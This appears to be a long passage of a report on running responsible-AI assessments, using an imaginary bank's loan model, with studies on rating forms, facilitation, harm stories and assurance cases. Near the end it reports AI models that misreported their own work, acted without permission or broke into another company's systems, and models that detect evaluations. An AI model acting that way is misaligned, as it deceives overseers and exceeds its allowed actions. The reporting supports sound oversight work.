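
Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Making the Right Thing*, studied 15 professionals in the United States, including designers, data scientists and business strategists, who had at least two years' experience of developing new uses for AI. The recruitment material didn't mention ethics, so the participants were probably less committed to the subject than volunteers for most research on responsible AI. The researchers put them into four teams of three or four, each playing colleagues at a fictional education company, and gave every team the same six ideas for AI products.

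Each participant first rated an idea alone, answering 15 questions with "high", "medium" or "low". The questions covered commercial matters such as revenue and running costs and ethical ones such as harm to users and biased errors. A shared sheet then showed everyone's ratings side by side in colour, and a facilitator steered the discussion towards the biggest disagreements. Finally, the team agreed where to place the idea on a grid of risk against benefit. Participants had about five minutes to rate each idea, and the team had ten minutes to discuss three of them.

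Disagreements were common, but every team reached consensus on all six ideas. All four teams judged two ideas to be high in risk and low in benefit: a system that grades teachers' performance, and one that monitors students' faces and posture during exams for signs of cheating. Most teams thought an AI careers adviser and a programming tutor offered high benefits at low risk.

Teams agreed quickly about risks but took much longer over benefits, because people kept asking who would receive them. The programming tutor, for example, might save a university money while taking paid work away from student tutors. Many participants revised their ratings after hearing a colleague explain an issue outside their own expertise. They found it useful to rate the ideas alone first, but said those ratings would have been of limited use if they hadn't also seen other people's.

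The exercise shows that people who have just met can use ratings to find and settle their disagreements in a few minutes. It also shows that ethical objections can count against a product that would help its buyers. Participants expected the teacher-grading system to benefit school administrators, but rejected it largely because it would harm teachers, who would neither use it nor pay for it.

The consensus doesn't show that the teams were right, since nobody built the products to find out. The researchers drew inspiration for the high-risk ideas from a database of AI incidents, so the teams may have agreed about them because they were obviously bad. Each team also had to choose one position on the grid quickly, and nobody had much reason to keep disagreeing. As Jung and colleagues point out, participants might have behaved differently with ideas of their own. No team did the exercise without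 ratings, so a plain discussion might have worked just as well.

The ratings also had no total and no threshold, so nobody could gain by distorting an answer. Participants brought up privacy law, which the questions left out, and seemed puzzled by the omission. This is some evidence that a rating sheet doesn't have to narrow a discussion if the ratings are used only to start it. If the bank copies the method, it should keep the individual ratings on file, because an average, like a total, could hide the one serious risk that the call-centre manager saw.

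### When having to justify an answer helps

A scored form usually means that someone will have to defend the answers. In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the many psychology experiments on how this expectation affects judgement. Most were laboratory studies on topics far from AI, so they too apply only by analogy, but they help explain why the same form can produce careful thought in one team and excuses in another.

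Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to make people think harder and more self-critically when they learn about it before forming an opinion and don't know what their audience wants to hear. The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy, and more interested in how people reach a judgement than in a particular result, and people should regard its questions as legitimate.

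When people have to justify their views to an audience whose opinion they know, they tend to move towards that opinion, which saves them the effort of working out their own. If they have already committed themselves to a position, they look for reasons why they were right. In a 1989 experiment by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, people who expected to justify their views on controversial issues to a stranger of unknown opinions considered more sides of the question, but only if they hadn't yet stated a position. Those who had became more defensive.

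The bank's form fails several of these conditions when the product manager fills it in two days before launch. The team has already decided to release the model, and a published threshold shows which answer would allow the launch. The experiments suggest that this team will put its effort into defending the release. It would probably reason better if it learned at the start of the project that a well-informed reviewer would ask how it chose which groups to test. The reviewer should avoid hinting at the right answer and give credit for a test that found a problem.

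Even good accountability can't supply knowledge that people lack, so a data scientist who doesn't understand a fairness metric may take more care and still misuse it. Accountability can also make some errors worse. In some experiments, people who had to justify a prediction gave more weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they were trying to use everything they had been told. A team that expects hard questions might likewise pad its form with facts that have little to do with the risk.

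### Testing the same form with and without a score

None of these studies gave some teams a form with a score and others the same form without one. Such an experiment may not exist, given how few controlled experiments of any kind there are on responsible AI in companies. The nearest comparison is in the classroom study, where students rated their concern about generative AI, and the responsibility of machine learning experts for dealing with the issues, from 1 to 5:

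| Form | Students | Average change in concern | Average change in experts' responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (with a live score) | 12 | +0.08 | +0.42 |
| US chief information officers | 12 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| Microsoft | 14 | +0.43 | +0.21 |

Concern rose least among students who used the scored form, but this is weak evidence that a score is reassuring. Across 12 students, an average rise of 0.42 is five points in total, and a rise of 0.08 is one point. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests. The forms also have different questions, and the researchers suspect that the Canadian form's thorough sections on mitigations explain the larger change in responsibility. Professionals may also respond differently from students. Jung and colleagues tested early versions of their exercise largely on students, who were often slow and hesitant, whereas the professionals found it easy.

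A better experiment would give every team the same questions about the same system and randomly assign each team to see no score, a score only after submitting its answers, or a running total and a threshold. Teams shown the threshold would need a real reason to stay below it, such as avoiding an extra hour of review.

The researchers would hide several problems in a file on an imaginary loan model and give the file to every team. For example, a table might show wrongful refusals of recent immigrants, and a complaint might contradict the developer's account of the appeals process. At least one problem should be a serious harm that no question on the form covers. If teams with a score found the other problems but missed this one more often than teams without a score, that would be good evidence that scoring narrows attention.

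The other effects need their own measures. The researchers could log every answer that a team changed after seeing its total, and check whether the team had also changed the design. A week later, they could ask each participant privately why the model was acceptable, and count how many could cite only the score. Judges who didn't know which version a team had used would grade the proposed changes. To study disagreement, the researchers could collect each participant's ratings privately and show those ratings to half the teams in each group before the discussion.

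The experiment would need to be fairly large. Teammates influence one another, so each team counts as a single result. Suppose 60% of teams found the hidden harm without a score and 40% found it with one. The researchers would need about 97 teams per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the figures were 70% and 30%, about 24 teams per version would be enough.

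The bank could run a simpler version on its own two hundred projects. It would score every project, so that the central office could still decide which to review first, but show the scores to only half the teams. Since nobody knows in advance what is wrong with a real system, people from outside the teams would then have to examine a random sample from each half and count the problems the forms had missed.

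## Running the discussion

A bank can write excellent questions and still get a poor discussion, for example if the most senior person answers first and everyone else agrees. The Dutch government has some of the best records of how these sessions go. In 2023, Utrecht University and a government IT team guided public bodies through fifteen pilots of the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), a set of questions that people in different roles discuss together. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants who had doubted its usefulness were always pleasantly surprised. They liked hearing how colleagues in other roles had made their decisions.

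Participants also complained that the process was sometimes slow and that some questions were hardly relevant, and they struggled to get everyone they needed to take part. The complaints are probably more reliable than the praise, because the organisations had volunteered and Utrecht University had developed the assessment.

### A ninety-minute session

The procedure below is for the bank's loan model. It combines practices from several studies, but none of them tested the whole sequence.

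Before inviting anyone, the facilitator asks the product manager what the session is for, who wants it, and who will own and read the finished document. The Dutch organisations often didn't know when an answer was good enough, and Straatman and colleagues found that settling the document's purpose in advance helped.

The bank then invites the product manager, the data scientist, the call-centre manager, a lawyer and a debt adviser. A facilitator from another department brings the group to six. The product manager doesn't run the session because they would want the model to be judged ready. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, kept their workshops to between four and seven participants. They cite earlier research that smaller groups produce a narrower range of ideas, while in larger ones a few people dominate and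 the rest wait to speak. The six should meet in person if they can, as Straatman and colleagues recommend.

Before the meeting, everyone reads two pages on what the model does, whom it affects, and what the team has and hasn't tested. Otherwise, the data scientist could spend half the meeting explaining the model. The meeting starts with ten minutes of factual questions, so that people don't argue over facts they could look up.

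For the next ten minutes, each person silently writes down the harms that worry them most and rates each one's likelihood and severity on the form. People who hear a confident colleague first may adjust their own answer or keep it to themselves. The professionals in Jung and colleagues' study also found it useful to rate ideas alone before comparing ratings. The bank could ask for these answers in advance to save time, but busy people would probably skip them.

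The bank's facilitator then puts all the ratings on a screen and starts with the largest differences. The facilitator could use a fixed order for everyone's first comment and then let people reply freely. Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics Training Agents*, tested an online ethics discussion with 45 science and engineering students, in which an AI facilitator asked who wanted to speak and put the volunteers in random order. Students found that this worked well for hearing a wide range of ideas, but one said it was hard to explore any of them in depth because nobody could interrupt.

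If two people still disagree after about ten minutes, the facilitator writes down both ratings, the reason for each, and what evidence would settle the matter. This is quicker than forcing agreement, and the release committee will learn that the question is still open.

Each action gets one owner, a date, and a description of what the owner will show the others when it is done. If "the team" owns an action, everyone can assume that somebody else is doing it. The owner also has to take part in the discussion, or the product manager may assign the work to a colleague who doesn't know about it and has no time for it.

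At the end, everyone answers one more question in writing: "What should we have talked about and didn't?" This gives anyone who couldn't find the right moment to speak a last chance to raise a point.

| Step | Length | Total for six people |
|---|---|---|
| Reading beforehand | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| Factual questions | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| Private answers | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| Discussing the largest differences | 40 minutes | 4 hours |
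| Recording disagreements | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| Assigning actions | 15 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Last written question | 5 minutes | 0.5 hours |
| Facilitator's preparation and write-up | 3 hours | 3 hours |

The total is 14 working hours per project, which is hard to justify for a tool that sorts office mail. Covering all two hundred of the bank's projects would take 2,800 hours, while covering only the twenty riskiest would take 280.

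### One risk, two ratings

Suppose one of the risks on the form is that an applicant can't get a wrongful refusal corrected. The data scientist rates the likelihood low, and the call-centre manager rates it high. They could argue at length about the word "likely", so the facilitator asks each to describe the applicant they had in mind.

The data scientist pictured someone who applies on the bank's website, where an appeal button appears directly under the refusal. The call-centre manager pictured someone who applies in a branch, where an employee types in the details and the customer never sees the screen. The letter that arrives two days later doesn't mention appeals. Each of them gave a reasonable rating for the applicant they had in mind.

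The facilitator splits the risk in two, rating it low for online applicants and high for branch applicants. The product manager agrees to add appeal instructions to the letter before launch, and the call-centre manager will find out by Friday how many applications come through branches. If the team had settled on "medium", the rating would have been wrong for both groups and the letter might have stayed as it was.

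Something similar happened in one of Seo and colleagues' groups. While discussing a smart contact lens that records what its wearer sees, one student listed the company's data manager among the people involved. Another student thought of data protection and assumed the point was obvious. Then an AI participant asked what "data manager" meant, and the first student explained that a data manager could look at users' information without permission. The first student later admitted naming the data manager without much thought. The second student had been reluctant to ask such a basic question, so the facilitator should be willing to ask several questions of this kind.

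### Stories of harm for people who see none

The session depends on people having something to write in the ten silent minutes. The data scientists Nahar and colleagues observed at work mostly saw no ethical concerns in their projects and might have left the page blank. The researchers later tested in an experiment whether stories of harm would help.

The researchers advertised the study as being about evaluating machine learning in general, because people with no interest in responsible AI were unlikely to volunteer for a study about it. They analysed results from 29 practitioners, five of whom turned out to be champions. Each participant worked alone with a researcher for about an hour, thinking aloud while looking for possible harms in one of their own projects. Participants used the allocation and stereotyping goals from Microsoft's template, in random order.

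Participants saw no stories during the first task. For the second, the researchers randomly gave each participant either two ordinary stories or two "sticky" ones about harms the participant's own system could cause. A language model wrote both kinds, at about 175 words each. It wrote the ordinary stories from a single instruction. For the sticky ones, the researchers' software had the model identify people a developer might overlook, rewrite predictable plots, add concrete details and pick the most severe results. In one example, software that schedules lift repairs gives low priority to a building's accessible lift because only one employee uses it. The lift becomes unreliable, his complaints change nothing, and he is trapped for hours during a shareholder meeting.

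| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Categories of harm in first task | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| New categories in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

Participants who read sticky stories spent twice as long on the second task as those who read ordinary ones, and found about one more new category of harm. Both differences were statistically significant after the researchers controlled for experience, earlier attitude to responsible AI and results on the first task.

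Some people's views changed noticeably. A participant who worked on code generation had said societal harms had nothing to do with the field, and spent two minutes on the first task without listing any. They called a sticky story "hypothetically possible, but very implausible", but then recognised that their tool could work worse for code not written in English. By contrast, several people in the ordinary group skimmed the stories, and one asked whether to copy and paste the most relevant story as an answer. The few champions did about equally well with either kind of story.

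Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 of the participants and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. Of the three who had read ordinary stories, one had changed nothing, and the other two reported a vague intention and some future plans. This is encouraging, but nobody verified the reported changes, and people who had done something were probably more likely to reply.

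The no-story task always came first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reading any story from the effect of practice or tiredness. The comparison between ordinary and sticky stories is more reliable because both came second, but the sticky-story group had found fewer categories in the first task, which left it more to add. Over both tasks, the sticky-story group averaged about 2.2 categories and the ordinary-story group about 1.5, a smaller gap than in new categories alone.

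Nahar and colleagues point out that time is only a proxy for thought, because confusion also slows people down. Some of the new categories may have come directly from the stories, which were more varied than the ordinary ones. The participants worked alone, so the experiment didn't test how stories affect teams.

Still, this is one of very few controlled experiments on getting reluctant practitioners to look for harms in their own systems, and the difference in time was large. The bank could include two such stories in the reading for any team that leaves the harms section of its form empty.

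### Do vivid stories distort judgements of likelihood?

Nahar and colleagues made the stories severe partly because of research on the affect heuristic, people's tendency to judge a risk by how strongly they feel about it. Severe stories help get attention, but they can also distort estimates of likelihood. In a 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, participants thought tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma, although asthma killed about twenty times as many. A team that has just read about a man trapped in a lift might likewise overrate dramatic failures and overlook a dull, common one, such as an upload page that loses applicants' documents.

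The experiment can't show whether this happened, because the researchers didn't ask how likely participants thought the harms were. A vivid story can also have the opposite effect. Some participants found one far-fetched, and a reader who does may dismiss a milder, quite likely version of the same harm. In a separate test of 240 stories, a language model judged 89% of the sticky stories relevant to the system in question, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones. The researchers had found that the model's ratings mostly agreed with a human's.

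The bank can reduce the problem by using stories only to find harms, and setting them aside before anyone estimates likelihood. Asking about likelihood and severity separately also helps. The raters in Govers and colleagues' study scored each risk for plausibility, probability and severity. The bank's facilitator could also ask, "Out of 1,000 applicants, how many would this happen to, and what is that figure based on?" If nobody knows, the team should record that. An improbable harm can still be bad enough to prevent, but the team should argue that openly and not inflate the probability.

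### Who feels free to criticise

Someone who has written down a concern may still decide not to mention it. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied "license to critique", the feeling that one is allowed to criticise. The term comes from research on sustainability standards. They recruited 16 people from four existing teams, three at two large companies and one made up of activists concerned with policing and prison technology.

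Each team played a card game called *What Could Go Wrong?* for 90 minutes. Players combine an AI product, such as autonomous food delivery, with a complication, such as a blind user or a swarm of locusts, and discuss what might happen. All but one of the participants then gave an individual interview and compared the game with ethics discussions at work.

Many participants paid close attention to who was in the room. During the game, one talked about the surveillance software on company laptops, but said she wouldn't have done so in front of managers. A woman without an engineering background said she doubted herself when she disagreed with a colleague: "he's an engineer, and he's been here 20 years, maybe I'm wrong". Another had heard that she was "too negative at work" and now voiced disagreement only on the subjects she felt most strongly about. One participant noticed that a young colleague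 who had recently joined hardly spoke.

People also avoided concerns that seemed out of scope, or beyond what the team could act on. Widder and colleagues see this as a soft way to dismiss criticism, since nobody has to say the concern is wrong. One participant described colleagues who wouldn't discuss the climate impact of large language models because the company had told them to use the models. In the bank's session, someone might ask whether to sell expensive loans to people already in debt, and be told that this is a question for marketing. That may be true, but nobody from marketing is in the room, and they will probably never hear about it.

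The game helped people speak more openly. One man told his teammates for the first time that he had worked on a robot that killed its operator, even though they all worked on physical systems and often discussed safety. But participants doubted that this openness would last once the conversation returned to real products. One had seen people discuss hypothetical cases freely in training and then become defensive when the subject was their own project.

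That is why a game, or even a skilled facilitator, may not change much. Players could speak freely because nothing depended on what they said, but the bank holds its session because what people say there has consequences. A facilitator can make sure that a junior data scientist gets a turn to speak, but has no control over that person's next pay rise. Widder and colleagues think a more realistic benefit of games is that people find out which colleagues share their concerns and can raise those concerns together later.

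People don't always hold back in front of a manager. Members of one team that played with its manager present said they didn't censor themselves. The study is small, and its participants had experience discussing AI ethics, so they were probably more comfortable with the subject than most engineers.

Anonymity is only a partial remedy, because in a group of six, colleagues can often guess who wrote a comment about call-centre complaints. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tried to solve this with a chatbot. They put 96 people into 24 groups of four, each with three randomly chosen seniors and one junior. In one condition, the chatbot regularly questioned the majority's view. In another, the junior could also send it private objections, which it rephrased and posted as its own.

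The chatbot's own counterarguments improved the atmosphere and participants' satisfaction. When it passed on the juniors' objections, the juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied, perhaps because it was unpleasant to watch colleagues dismiss their arguments as the chatbot's. The seniority was created only for the experiment, so the results could differ for people with a real boss.

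Two simpler precautions would take the bank little effort, though neither would remove the difference in power. The data scientist's manager could join only for the last half hour, when the team assigns actions and needs someone to approve the time for them. When anyone calls a concern out of scope, the facilitator could write it down with the name of someone whose job does cover it, then send it to that person.

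### When AI can help with brainstorming

Govers and colleagues studied how AI could help a team look for harms without doing the team's work. They divided each workshop into three stages: generating ideas, grouping them, and deciding on mitigations. They first designed their tool in five workshops with 28 people, then compared teams with and without it in ten workshops with another 54. The participants were company employees, researchers and students in England.

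An early version of the tool interrupted with suggestions every few minutes. Participants found this intrusive, and one called it "patronising". The final version responded only when asked. It gave hints during the first stage, grouped similar ideas during the second, and could look up real incidents involving similar products.

Six of the ten evaluation workshops discussed a chatbot companion, and four discussed a system for monitoring kidney patients and allocating transplants. Five raters who worked in law or AI engineering then scored every idea:

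| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Average severity of risks (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Mitigations listed | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Average effectiveness of mitigations (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.40 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

For the chatbot, the teams with AI listed more risks and mitigations, and the raters judged these more plausible and easier to engage with. For the kidney system, the AI teams proposed twice as many mitigations, which scored slightly better. They found only four more risks, which were more specific to the system but no more severe. Govers and colleagues suggest that AI helps most when a team knows enough about the subject to build on the AI's suggestions.

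However, the design implies only three teams on each side for the chatbot and two for the kidney system, so one unusually good team could account for much of any difference between the sides. The raters also weren't chosen for medical knowledge, so their scores for the kidney system are less reliable.

Participants mostly turned to the AI when they had run out of ideas or time. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from it. The risks it suggested tended to be about what the model could or couldn't do, while people more often thought of slow effects on society. Many participants valued the tool more for sorting notes than for suggesting ideas, and some worried that its suggestions would steer them away from ideas of their own.

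Govers and colleagues therefore recommend using little AI at the start and more later. That suits the bank's session, where people should write their private answers without AI, and the facilitator can then use it to group similar answers and ask what the team has missed. But a team that waits until the last five minutes to use AI may accept whatever it suggests. One participant said people became less critical of the tool under pressure.

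The teams that used AI on the chatbot also felt less anxious about the product and more comfortable recommending it to a friend. The researchers count this as a benefit, which it could be if the mitigations are good. But nobody had built or tested them, so the reassurance may have been premature.

AI is a poor substitute for a colleague who disagrees. Seo and colleagues gave three AI participants different ethical outlooks, based on care, duty and practicality, but students reported that the AI participants accepted nearly every point anyone made. The students rated their human peers higher for contribution, diversity of views and influence. Even if the bank includes AI participants in its discussion, it still needs to invite the debt adviser.

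### Signs of an empty discussion

A discussion can follow every step above and still achieve nothing. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, the participant who asked about copying and pasting a story listed almost the same harms before and after reading the stories. The bank's facilitators can look for similar signs in their records, though most of them can also have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
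|---|---|---|
| Several projects have identical answers | They use the same component | Whether any answer is true only of this system |
| The record contains no disagreement | The risks are minor and obvious | Whether the private ratings differed |
| The answers are the same before and after the session | The team had already studied the problem | Whether it has dated test results |
| The design, tests and release plan haven't changed | An earlier session led to the changes | Whether any of the team's sessions has ever changed anything |
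| Every action is to "monitor" something | The data doesn't exist yet | What result would make the team act, and who would notice it |
| The team keeps calling the same concern out of scope | It belongs to another department | Whether that department has received it |

One of these signs in a single record means little. If a facilitator has run ten sessions on high-risk systems and none led to a new test or a design change, the bank should probably change the sessions or stop holding them. But it shouldn't turn the signs into requirements. If every record must contain a disagreement, most teams will record just one trivial disagreement.

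## Backing answers with evidence and deciding on release

After its ninety-minute discussion, the bank's team has a list of risks, ratings and promised actions. Most of the list reflects the beliefs of the six people present. The release committee did not attend, and it needs to know which of those beliefs someone has tested.

### Turning an answer into a claim that someone can check

Suppose the loan team builds a second version of the model that also considers rent payments, to give it more information about applicants with no credit history. On the form, the team writes, "Version 2 treats recent immigrants fairly." Nobody can test this claim as written, because the team hasn't said what it compared or how large a difference would count as unfair.

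The team then runs version 2 on a fresh sample of past borrowers, since a model often performs better on the records its developers used to build it. Among those who repaid, version 2 would have refused 44 of 800 recent immigrants (5.5%) and 30 of 750 other borrowers (4%). The first version's figures were 11% and 4%, so the gap has shrunk from 7 percentage points to 1.5.

It would be tempting to claim that the gap is now under 2 points. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 3.6 points, so the true gap could easily be 3. If it really is 1.5, the bank would need about 18 times as many borrowers to rule out a gap of 2. The team is better off making a weaker claim that its data can support:

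| Part of the row | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | Among applicants who would repay, version 2 refuses recent immigrants at a rate less than 4 percentage points above the rate for others |
| Evidence | Test on past borrowers who repaid: 44 of 800 against 30 of 750, a gap of 1.5 points (−0.6 to 3.6), with the date, the model version and a link to the results |
| What the evidence does not show | How the model treats the kind of applicant the bank has always refused; whether branch and online applicants get different results; whether a gap of almost 4 points would be acceptable |
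| Owner | The data scientist, by name, and a named deputy |
| Result that would reopen the question | A gap of 4 points or more in a quarterly retest, recent immigrants winning appeals twice as often as others, or any change to the model or its data |

The committee should send back any row that leaves out what the evidence doesn't show. Here, the bank could learn more about the kind of applicant it has always refused by lending to a small random sample of people the model would turn down. The bank would lose money on some of these loans, and a few borrowers would be left with debts they can't pay, so the experiment would need its own ethical discussion.

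The team should choose the reopening figures before it sees new results. Otherwise, when the gap reaches 4.5 points, somebody will argue that the limit should have been 5.

Only claims that could change the release decision need a row like this. For other claims, a sentence is enough.

### Arguments that connect the claims

The loan team might have ten of these rows, and the committee has to judge whether together they justify a release. Safety engineers use an assurance case to make this kind of judgment. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe it as a structured argument that a critical or complex system, such as an aircraft, will be acceptably safe in its intended context. The engineers start with one broad claim and divide it into smaller claims until each is supported by a piece of evidence.

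Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, set out six steps that safety engineers already used. The bank could apply them as follows:

1. State the claim: the loan model is acceptably fair to recent immigrants.
2. Define its terms, such as who counts as a recent immigrant, which loans the claim covers and how large a gap is acceptable.
3. Choose a way to argue for it, for instance by taking each point at which the bank could treat an immigrant worse: the prediction, the refusal letter and the appeal.
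4. Explain why this way of arguing is adequate, including why those three points are enough.
5. Write a smaller claim for each point.
6. Attach the evidence, such as the test results, the letter and the records of past appeals.

An ordinary form has no equivalent of the fourth step. Every answer on a form can be true while the answers as a whole miss something. If the team has to defend its choice of three points, the call-centre manager might object that some immigrants never receive a prediction because the website doesn't accept their documents.

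Burr and Leslie, both at the Alan Turing Institute in London, wanted to extend the method from safety to goals such as fairness and explainability. They thought documentation templates were useful but far from enough, and that audits tend to come too late to influence how people build a system. A team that develops its argument throughout the project can find a gap in the evidence while there is still time to fill it. They also wanted affected people to take part, partly to guard against "ethics washing", where a company uses talk of ethics to improve its image.

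Porter and colleagues offer a reusable template for such arguments. Its four main principles are justice, doing good, avoiding harm and respect for human autonomy, with transparency supporting them. They apply the template to an imaginary robo-taxi service in a city centre. Developers could use an argument like this to justify the service, and a regulator could use it to find and challenge the claim that looks weakest.

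This method is harder to apply to ethics than to aircraft safety, because the bank's argument depends on a premise about how much unfairness is acceptable, which no test can establish. The method at least makes the team write that premise down. Both papers only propose and illustrate an approach, so they don't show that teams who write ethics cases build better products than teams who fill in forms.

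### A safety case that missed the danger

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2009) investigated the causes for the British government in *The Nimrod Review*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

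The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The Haddon-Cave Review called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a tick-box exercise. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

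The Nimrod safety case had a structured argument, plenty of time and an outside adviser, but the danger still went unnoticed. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* says the safety case was treated as paperwork when it should have been analysis. It also quotes Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, as saying that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

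An assurance case is vulnerable to this because its authors begin with the conclusion they want. If they already believe it, they will look for documents that support it and stop when they have enough. The bank's version of "safe anyway" might be that its old scoring system ran for twenty years with few complaints, although people the system wrongly refused would rarely have known to complain. The bank could ask one person to write the best argument that the model is unfair, and give it to the committee with the assurance case. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", which would at least remind authors to look for risks.

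In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) compared building a safety case to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on one's attitude. He is probably right. A bank can't require a good attitude, but it can encourage one by having people who know the model write the case and by thanking them when they find a fault.

Nobody holds a public inquiry when a good safety case prevents an aircraft fire, so the Nimrod Review isn't evidence that safety cases usually fail.

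### Four possible decisions

When the committee has read the evidence, it can do more than say yes or no:

| Decision | When it makes sense | What the bank's committee might write |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The evidence supports every claim that matters | "Release version 2 for personal loans up to €20,000." |
| Approve with conditions | There are gaps, but the bank can limit the harm while it fills them | "Until 31 March, an employee checks every refusal of a recent immigrant." |
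| Redesign | There is a serious fault with a plausible fix | "Remove postcodes from the model and repeat the test." |
| Stop | There is no plausible fix, or the bank shouldn't do this at all | "Do not build a model to find customers who will accept a higher interest rate." |

Committees will often be drawn to conditional approval, because it lets the product team launch and gives the critics written conditions. But by April the checks on refusals have ended and nobody remembers what they were supposed to show. It is safer for the permission itself to expire on 31 March, so that the product team has to return with results to keep the model running. The Ministry of Defence's guidance on safety cases has separate headings for caveats and their removal, and for what to do if a system turns out not to be safe enough.

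The product manager should present the evidence but not vote, since their performance review may depend on the launch. A senior risk officer with written authority to refuse could cast the deciding vote. A chief executive can usually overrule that officer, and a rule against it would probably just move the overruling into private conversations. Requiring a signed exception is more realistic. It should record which requirement the bank is waiving, why, what harm could follow, who accepts that risk and when the exception ends. The risk officer's original recommendation should stay in the same file.

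The bank should also count its exceptions. If fifteen of its twenty riskiest projects need one, the requirement is either unreasonable or not really in force.

### Release decisions at AI laboratories

The companies that build the most advanced AI models make these release decisions under heavy commercial pressure. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

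Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported for the Associated Press that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont described the decision as a delay, but Zeff reported that the company was giving up on this release and would work on the safety of later, more capable models. In the bank's terms, the decision was a stop for one model and a redesign for the next. Zeff also called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. Because the company gave up a product it had already built, this is better evidence of a working gate than any policy document, though it is only one case.

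Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. The company promises not to release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, but leadership has about as much discretion in deciding what is sufficient as the bank has in deciding what is "acceptably fair".

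OpenAI described its current procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. It had tightened its requirements for training, testing and release after research models broke into another company's systems in July. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that a model goes through three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release to the public. A safety review assesses the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. Public release requires further tests, including tests by outsiders for the most capable models. If the evidence falls short, the company may pause training or withhold the release.

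In other cases, developers have approved a release with conditions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, so it needed stronger safeguards for release. Conditions can also come from outside the company. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that in June the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approve access customer by customer.

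Laboratories also reverse earlier approvals. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for very long tasks that a limited number of staff were already using when it failed in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. Anthropic made a similar admission when it released Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*. The bank's row on recent immigrants needs a reopening condition for the same reason.

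### When a model recognises the test

A pass is weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested, because it might behave well only then. Models show increasing signs of detecting tests. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's article *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* quoted OpenAI's finding that its newest Astra model showed more signs of detecting when it was under evaluation.

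OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem in the company's fixed tests. The company also monitors models during training and internal use, simulates deployment, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. These methods should help because it is harder for a model to distinguish real work from a test when the evidence comes from real work. But the company can only collect that evidence after people have started using the model, so they face some of the risk before the evidence is available.

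The bank's loan model only turns numbers into a score, so it can't detect a test. The chatbot that explains refusals might be able to, if the bank builds it on a large language model. For the chatbot, the claims table should include a sample of real conversations, and "What the evidence does not show" should mention that it might behave differently in tests.

### How these gates compare with ethics assessments

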